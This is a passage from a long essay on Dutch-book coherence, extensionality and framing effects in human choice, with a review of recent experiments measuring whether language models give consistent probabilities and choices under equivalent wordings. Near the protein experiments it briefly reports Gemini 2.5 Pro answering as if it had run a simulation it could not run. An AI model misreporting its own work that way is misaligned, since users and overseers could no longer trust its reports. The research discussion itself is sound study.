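| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | 0.1/3 | 0.1/3 |

An argument about accuracy leads to the same choice without a bookmaker. We can measure an agent's error by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), much as we used squared differences for the estimators for random questions. If the agent assigns 0.4 and 0.6 to the two wordings about the lock, its error is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not the door is locked. If it assigns 0.5 to both, its error is 0.5 in either case, so it is more accurate in every possible world. But in the impossible world where only the second statement is true, assigning 0.4 and 0.6 gives an error of only 0.32, compared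 with 0.5. The argument therefore does not apply to an agent that has not ruled that world out.

Dogramaci objects that such a standard may be empty, since somebody might not have worked out any given statement. Pettigrew answers that it still applies to particular people. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational to doubt it, and he could still do so in a lapse of attention.

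A greater worry is that an agent could escape all criticism by never thinking. Pettigrew addresses this with I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. If thinking uses no resources, an agent should not expect it to lead to worse choices. An ideal agent with no limits therefore ought to be logically omniscient, whereas a bounded agent is open to criticism when the thinking would have been worth the resources it required.

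Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* restricts the argument in another way. In its example, Charlotte's probability for "London is a capital city" is 0.75, but she is slightly unsure of her own state of mind and gives only 0.8 to the claim that her probability is 0.75. A bookmaker who can see her probabilities pays her 80 pence for a promise of £1 if that claim is true. She thinks the bet is fair, but she is certain to lose 20 pence because the claim is true. Being unsure exactly how confident one is isn't incoherent, so Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent only if its bets would lose money under every interpretation of the words in them, apart from logical words like "not" and "all".

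By this test, the agent in the corridor is coherent. If "prime" meant "odd", the second statement would be about door 1, since 1 is the smallest odd factor of 8,633, and the two tickets would no longer cancel out. But the result of Mahtani's test doesn't depend on what the agent has worked out. An agent that had factored 8,633 and kept both prices would still count as coherent, while one that had no time to untangle a long contradiction made of "and", "or" and "not" would count as incoherent. Pettigrew's version seems better for judging bounded agents.

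### Refusing, learning and checking

Agents don't have to accept every bet. An agent that is unsure of its arithmetic could offer to buy a ticket on either wording at 40 cents and sell one at 60. A trader who buys one wording from the agent and sells it the other would then pay 60 cents and receive 40. The agent misses some good trades at prices between 40 and 60 cents but avoids a sure loss.

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory forum post, grants that real people can decline wagers but argues that every decision can be treated as a forced choice between sets of wagers from an imaginary bookmaker. This connects the argument to ordinary life, where declining to decide is also a decision. However, most decisions do not come from an opponent who pairs them to exploit an agent's inconsistencies. An agent offered only the 60-cent ticket may still overpay, but then it loses because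 60 cents is too much, not because it would have quoted 40 cents for another wording.

Experiments with machine-learning models support this distinction. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose which data to collect next. It defines a model as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next update. If the two differ by D, a trader who bets with the model before and after the update can take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth for certain. For a single yes-or-no statement, D is the gap between the current probability and the expected later one. An agent that gives a statement a probability of 0.6 now, but expects to give it 0.5 on average after an hour's computing, could lose 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of its wealth.

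Incoherence can also change what such a model does when there is no trader. One common goal is to collect the data that will most reduce uncertainty about some target. Statisticians write this goal in several ways, such as the expected fall in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) or the mutual information between the new data and the target. These formulas always agree for a coherent model, but with every approximate model that Reason and colleagues tested, they sometimes led to different choices of data, and using the entropy formula led to worse choices on average.

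The cost depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", which also seems a fair description of a Dutch book.

An agent that keeps losing to the same trader can also conclude that he knows something it doesn't, and either stop trading with him or find out what he knows. Logical induction builds this kind of learning into its standard, which allows only limited losses to an efficient trader.

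The agent cannot check all its prices beforehand because there can be too many possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market questions sort each day's return into four ranges, so four days have 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes and twenty days have about 10¹², each with its own column in M. The trader has the same difficulty if he has to search for a mistake in the agent's prices. But he can avoid the search by writing the statements himself, for example by basing them on the product of two large primes he has picked.

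So an agent has reason to be careful about statements that come from someone who wants to bet on them. In a case from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty arranges for Watson to be offered £100 if the following is true, at a price of £5:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)),

where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy. At that price Watson needs only a 5% chance of winning, and at first glance the sentence might well be true. But he takes it in pieces. The first half is true exactly when it is sunny, and the second exactly when it is windy and not sunny. They can't both be true, so he declines.

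If Watson had had only one second to answer, like the hurried agent, buying the ticket would have been unlucky but not foolish, even though Moriarty would have been just as certain to profit.

### How people respond to equivalent descriptions

People also choose differently when the same options are described in different words, as they did with the lung cancer treatments. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.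 Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions.

Some of them are defensible. As with the 50% chance of keeping one's teeth, people may read "at least" into both descriptions, and "at least 200 will be saved" is better news than "at least 400 will die". A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. A doctor who mentions the survivors and not the deaths may be hinting that the treatment is good, and a patient who takes the hint is responding to more than the wording.

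*Against extensionality*, by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022), reviews many other examples. People rate the same minced meat differently depending on whether the label gives the percentage of fat or of lean, and the label also affects how they think it tastes. They are more willing to wait a month for $10 rather than take $5 today when the options are worded as "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month". In a 1975 experiment, children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Those told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5.

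In the classic experiments, subjects usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent, and they tend to give up their inconsistent choices when they see both descriptions together. Like the hurried agent's error, theirs can be corrected with a little more attention. We can't infer from their error whether someone who sees the equivalence has to treat the two descriptions alike.

### Whether a description can matter to someone who sees the equivalence

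Tversky and Kahneman thought it could not. In 1986 they wrote that people violate extensionality too often for an accurate theory of choice to ignore, but that extensionality is "normatively indispensable". Bermúdez rejects the second claim. He argues that a person can rationally prefer an outcome to an alternative under one description of the outcome, and prefer the alternative under another, while knowing that both descriptions are of the same outcome. He calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and the preferences for cards P, R and Q have the same pattern.

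His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail against Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez's defence starts from the claim that people have to work out what their options are and see each one under some description, so nobody chooses between bare outcomes. Different descriptions bring out different reasons, and some reasons are almost impossible to notice under the wrong description. Someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all the relevant reasons, so they should consider it under several descriptions, and they may end up with a different preference under each. Bermúdez concludes that these preferences are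 rational if the person arrived at them rationally. He denies that they form a true circle, because the described outcomes can still be put in order, with one at the top and the other at the bottom.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that he confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, and has to weigh the two, as people do when they buy something good but expensive. Another way to keep extensionality is to include the description in what the agent chooses. Obeying a goddess and committing a murder are then different options, so preferring one to the other doesn't violate extensionality. But this changes what the agent cares about, as the instruction that mentions 89 does, and it could protect any framing effect from criticism.

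Weisel and Zultan's reply seems right about the final decision. Agamemnon either sacrifices Iphigenia or does not, and conflicting rankings cannot guide him. He needs to combine the reasons from both descriptions, and after that he no longer needs a preference that depends on only one description. Bermúdez is more convincing about what happens before the final decision. A bounded agent can't consider every reason at once, and redescribing an option is a way to find reasons it has missed.

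His examples are also not cases of logical equivalence. Following Artemis's will and killing Iphigenia coincide only because Artemis happens to demand the killing, and in other possible worlds she demands something else. Once an agent knows the arithmetic, it is harder to see what new reason it could discover by switching between "door 89" and "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633".

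Bermúdez's best everyday example is self-control. A man prefers another drink tonight to a clear head in the morning, but he prefers having resisted the drink to having it. He knows that he will have a clear head if and only if he resists. If he thinks of refusing the drink as resisting it, he can refuse and still do what he most prefers. Critics can say that he has simply remembered another advantage of refusing, such as pride in himself or evidence that he will resist next time. In either case, a trader could not easily pump money out of him as long as he chooses the description himself and keeps to it, because the pump works only on someone who lets the trader choose the description.

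## Whether language models treat equivalent questions and goals alike

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It cannot choose one description of an event and keep to it, because its users write the questions. Two users may ask about the same event in different words and get different answers, and the model has no record of one chat when it answers in the other.

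Most experiments on this question have a model state a probability, so they test its stated beliefs. Others have it say what it would choose in a described situation, which tests its stated preferences. Only a few record what a model does when it is allowed to act.

### Stated probabilities for stock returns

The largest of these tests of stated beliefs, by Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026), uses their measure of a trader's largest guaranteed profit. It covers 15 models, 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular day) and 365,100 queries. In the basic version, each query showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without the stock's name, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in one or more given ranges. There were 14 questions, one for every combination of one, two or three of the four possible ranges. The model answered each question in a separate session.

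A trader could make an average of 0.2 cents per dollar of total stake from GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents from Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell in between. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two together, which allows a sure profit of about 1.1 cents.

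The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. They first compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. In some sets, four questions split a fifth question into cases, so the four answers should add up to the fifth. For example, the fifth question might be whether stock A will end in its lowest range, and the other four whether it will do so while stock B ends in each of its four ranges. In other sets, the questions about both stocks were spread out so that no such sum applied. The trader made about 0.1 cents more from the sets where the sum applied, and about 0.2 cents more in a similar test with one stock on two days. Both increases are large, since the model normally loses 0.2 cents.

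Irrelevant remarks had a bigger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent, and some raised the trader's profit about tenfold. The worst were notes that the user felt optimistic about the stock and that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. A user's optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, but the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so it gave the model no reason to contradict itself.

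Adding useful information to the query did not reliably make answers more coherent either. Answers became more coherent when the query listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when it named the company, quoted a headline or prescribed a forecasting procedure. Putting all 14 questions in one query helped most, reducing the profit to about what rounding would produce.

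### One event under two descriptions

The 14 stock questions are all about different events, so they do not test extensionality. In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested it directly in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They wrote ten pairs of questions about future events, with both questions in a pair meant to describe the same event. They also tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1, and whether the model gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. They used ten sets of questions for each rule, or 30 in all.

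The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Gemini and Gemma, unlike Qwen, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows the models' answers to two pairs of questions, asked in separate chats.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | 20% | 20% |
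| Will the death toll from that conflict reach four figures before 2027? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Will courts *block* new limits on postal voting before the 2028 US election? | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Will courts *strike down* those limits before the 2028 US election? | 35% | 70% | 60% |

When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the sets. When they were asked one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma, and also fell markedly for Qwen.

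These rates do not show what reasoning contributes, because Gemini and Gemma differ from Qwen in age and in many other ways, and Filbry and colleagues ran no model both with and without reasoning on this test.

The separate-chat rates probably overstate how often models violate extensionality. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and set the models to choose their words partly at random. A model might therefore give two different answers to the same question, and asking each question twice would have shown how often this happens. Some of the pairs are also not quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% and 60% are coherent. Gemini's and Gemma's answers are not, because a court that strikes down a rule also blocks it. Another pair asks whether Nvidia's share price will *close* below $100 and whether it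 will *dip* below $100, but the price could dip below $100 during the day and recover before the close. The two India and Pakistan questions are equivalent, though, and a trader could make a sure 7 cents from Gemini on each pair of $1 tickets.

The improvement within a single chat suggests that the models, like people in framing experiments, can usually recognise an equivalence when given both descriptions. It also fits well with Elga and Rayo's theory, which assigns separate probabilities for each condition, if each chat counts as a condition. But a model might just be repeating its last answer when a question looks similar. An experimenter could test this by including pairs that look alike but describe different events.

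### How training on text can make style matter

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that some of this inconsistency comes from what language models learn to do, and would remain however large the models became. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026 and has not had external peer review.

Suppose Ann and Bob each write 100 texts about door 89. Ann always writes that it is locked and Bob always writes that it is not, so each of them is consistent. Ann writes 70 of her texts in a formal style and 30 in a casual one, while Bob writes 30 formally and 70 casually. The door is then described as locked in 70 of the 100 formal texts and 30 of the 100 casual ones.

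During training, a language model incurs a penalty of −ln *q* whenever it gave probability *q* to the words that actually came next. Let *f* be the fraction of formal texts that continue with "locked". If the model gives "locked" a probability of *q* after a formal opening, its average penalty is

−*f* ln *q* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this function is −*f*/*q* + (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *f*. The best possible predictor therefore gives "locked" a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in a casual one.

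In general, let Ann write formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and Bob with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so that ρ measures how closely style is tied to author. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a formal text is Ann's is

½ · (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ · (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ · (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2,

and the probability that a casual text is hers is (1 − ρ)/2. These are also the model's probabilities for "locked", and they differ by ρ. A trader can buy a $1 ticket from the model by asking casually and sell it one by asking formally. He then makes ρ dollars whether or not the door is locked. In the example ρ is 0.4, so he makes 40 cents on two tickets, or 20 cents per dollar of total stake.

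More text of the same kind would not remove the difference between the model's answers to a formal and a casual version of one question, because the model already predicts that text as well as possible. Training scores the model's prediction for each text separately and never compares the two answers.

One objection is that the model is doing nothing wrong, because style is evidence of who wrote a text and a predictor that ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that users choose the style of their questions freely, and a casually worded question is no evidence that the door is unlocked. This seems right, and it means that the gap is not a failure of reasoning. An agent that has not factored 8,633 can remove its inconsistency by thinking, but the model in the example would have the same gap even with unlimited computing power, because it predicts what people write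 and the user is asking about a door.

The theorem applies to models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train chat assistants further to make their answers useful, which could narrow or widen the gap.

Dragonevskiy looked for such gaps in four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models judged statements about topics such as capital cities, mountain heights and invented people. They answered yes or no in Russian in one format, and true or false in English in the other. The table gives a trader's guaranteed profit in cents per dollar of total stake. The first column of figures is for related statements in the same format, and the other two are for the same statement in both formats.

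| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across formats | Statements with a cross-format profit above 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.4 | 15.1 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 6.4 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 | 7.0 | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to measure the profit within a format, and to count a median below 5 cents for every model as a reason to abandon the project. All four models had medians below 5 cents. Dragonevskiy noticed the larger profits across formats only afterwards, and they do not isolate the effect of style, since the formats also differ in language and in the answers they allow.

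The largest Qwen model did worse than the middle one mainly on facts it had not learned well. It was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but for mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit from a statement and its negation or paraphrase was 43 to 48 cents, close to the maximum of 50. A model reaches that maximum if, for example, it assigns 100% probability both to the claim that one mountain is higher than another and to the negation of that claim.

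Low profits can also be misleading, because a model that is sure of everything can pass many tests of coherence without knowing much. The two larger Qwen models gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. The measurements are also easy to get wrong. Dragonevskiy read each probability from the first fragment of the model's answer, and had to discard a run because one answer option began with the same fragment as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results.

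Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an extra penalty equal to the profit of the best trader who bets on two statements at a time. In about half of the runs, the model became coherent by giving probabilities that did not depend on what was true. For instance, it might give every statement a probability of 0.5, which no trader can exploit. A further penalty for errors about known facts largely solved this problem. With both penalties, the trader's average profit across formats was 4.1 cents, compared with 11.6 cents for models trained only on the facts, and both kinds of model judged new facts about equally well. The penalty for errors alone did not reduce the profit across formats.

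The same training cut the profit across formats from 12.5 to 6.1 cents for Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. It also roughly halved the profit for Qwen2.5-7B, but after one of the four runs with that model, it judged facts with close to chance accuracy.

So it helps to compare a model's answers to different versions of a question during training, at least for small models and simple statements. The theorem remains untested, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges, because nobody measured how style and opinion were related in the text these models learned from. Researchers could test it directly by training a small model from scratch on the writings of two invented authors, varying ρ, and checking whether the gap in the model's answers changes with ρ.

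### Ideal rationality and the gains from reasoning

In a 2024 manuscript, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that language models can never be ideally rational. According to Filbry and colleagues, his reason is that the probabilities the models state are samples of text.

Sampling can make a model give different answers to equivalent questions even when the wording has no effect on it. Suppose a model asked for the probability that door 89 is locked answers "0.7" nine times out of ten and "0.6" otherwise, and answers in exactly the same way when asked about the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, which is also door 89. Its answers in two separate chats will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a trader can profit from the difference.

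If ideal rationality requires an agent to be coherent every time, a model with any chance of treating equivalent questions or goals differently is not ideally rational. But no bounded agent can reliably meet that standard for long lists of complicated statements, so it is more useful to ask how close a model can get and what keeps it from getting closer.

Random sampling does not seem to be the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each stock question five times, it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, and averaging the five answers made it only slightly more coherent. Most of its incoherence would therefore remain if the model always chose its most likely answer.

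Reasoning and computer code can correct some systematic errors. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins with measurable properties, told a model exactly how those properties were distributed, and asked it to update its probabilities after each measurement. In one example with four proteins, the correct probability for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

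Better probabilities also led to better decisions. In the full experiment, the model chose which measurement to make next, and Filbry and colleagues compared it with a program that updated its probabilities perfectly. Models without reasoning identified the protein much less reliably than this program, while Gemma with reasoning matched it throughout.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and answered as if it had. It gave one protein a probability of 0.85 when the correct value was 0.26. Once it could write and run Python code, it ran the simulation and got 0.27.

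These gains are compatible with Goldstein's conclusion, because an agent can improve a great deal without becoming ideal. They also concern a different task from the one with paired descriptions. The protein problems have correct answers, so a model that calculates correctly should give the same answer to two wordings of the same problem. Similarly, a model that can run code could factor 8,633 at once and find that both descriptions pick out door 89. Nobody can calculate the probability of a war this way. Gemma reasoned about the number of deaths in both chats but still answered 20% in one and 10% in the other, perhaps because the two wordings led it to consider different things.

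### Choices in described situations

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026) tested the stated preferences of 82 models from 11 families, far more models than the tests of probabilities covered, using a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model answered two versions of the problem 20 times each. One version emphasised the risk to the individual and the other emphasised cooperation, but the paper treats them as logically equivalent. The models chose option B in 4.3% of their answers to the first version and 68.8% of their answers to the second.

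That 64-point gap is larger than the 50-point gap between Tversky and Kahneman's two groups of students. However, responses varied widely between model families, so the average does not describe a typical model.

Giving models more information does not reliably remove the effect of wording. In the November 2026 experiment *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, each of six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as either lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none. The cards narrowed the gap in choices between the two wordings in most models. But of the 18 combinations of model and card limit (two, three or four), only 2 had a gap clearly within 10 percentage points. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive.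 Gaps of between 28 and 66 points remained in two models.

Reasoning may do more than information to make models treat equivalent problems alike. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to whether a problem mentions gains or losses. But the two sets of models may differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

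Like a person, a model may respond to more than the wording. For instance, it might take an emphasis on cooperation as a hint about what other voters will do. *Framing Matters* (May 2026) argues that research on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. To isolate framing, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change only which of them stand out.

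Another difficulty is that an agent that chooses differently under two wordings may be indifferent between the options, in which case either choice is rational. *Revealed Rationality*, an August 2026 paper by Isaiah Andrews, one of the two economists who ran the stock test, suggests a method that can get around this. Besides the betting test for probabilities, it proposes giving a model a budget and a list of prices and seeing what it buys. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact condition under which such purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function.

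Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit and always prefers more fruit to less. It buys mostly whatever the list mentions first:

| Order on the list | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pears, apples | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Apples, pears | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

Each purchase cost $10. At the prices in the first row, 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only $8. The model could have bought them and had $2 left for more fruit, so it must strictly prefer 2 apples and 4 pears. But at the prices in the second row, 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost $8, so it must also strictly prefer 4 apples and 2 pears. No utility function fits both purchases, even one that is indifferent between the two bundles.

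To test whether the order of the list affects a model's choices, an experimenter would run many such problems with the order fixed and then with it varied. If the choices were consistent only when the order was fixed, the model's preferences would depend on the wording. Andrews also suggests using investment problems to test whether a model's beliefs and preferences together fit those of an agent that maximises expected utility and does not seek risk.

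### What agents do with equivalent tasks

An agent that states different preferences under two wordings might still act the same way under both, so its actions need testing too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, on 300 mazes ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received each maze as text, with one symbol per square, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It tried each maze ten times.

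Arghal and colleagues then rotated the mazes, reflected them, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. Each change produces a very different text but leaves the shortest route just as long. The model's performance did not change significantly on any of their measures, including the share of its moves that followed a shortest route.

This is the best evidence here that a language model can treat equivalent tasks alike when it acts. But it covers only equivalent mazes, because the wording of the goal stayed the same. It also compares only overall performance, so the model could have made different mistakes in a maze and its mirror image, as long as it made mistakes about equally often in both.

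An irrelevant object affected the same agent's behaviour, as the remarks about coffee affected the results on the stock questions. In some mazes the agent had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time.

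Instructions can also differ in how much they leave the agent to work out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, gave agents 64 software and research tasks in two versions. One version stated every requirement. The other stated only what a user with a partial understanding might ask for, but the agent could find every remaining requirement by examining the project. For example, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice.

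The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction, even though the models could submit their work up to four times and received a report of what went wrong after each failure. This resembles the case of an agent whose order mentions the smallest prime factor of 8,633, because in both cases the agent has access to everything it needs to identify the right action but has to do some work to find it. It is not a failure of extensionality, because the two instructions are not logically equivalent. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents not looking at the decisive record or not drawing the right conclusion from it, rather than to poor programming.

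Neither experiment gives an agent the same goal in two equivalent wordings, but the mazes would be well suited to this. An experimenter could tell the agent to go to column 7, or to go to the column numbered with the smallest prime factor of 91, and compare its routes. If the agent did worse with the second instruction, the experimenter could tell it that 91 is 7 × 13 and rerun the maze. If the agent had only missed the equivalence, it should then do as well as it did with the first instruction. If it still took different routes, the wording would be affecting its actions in some other way. Adding a locked door in column 7 could also show whether the second instruction makes the agent more likely to try column 13.
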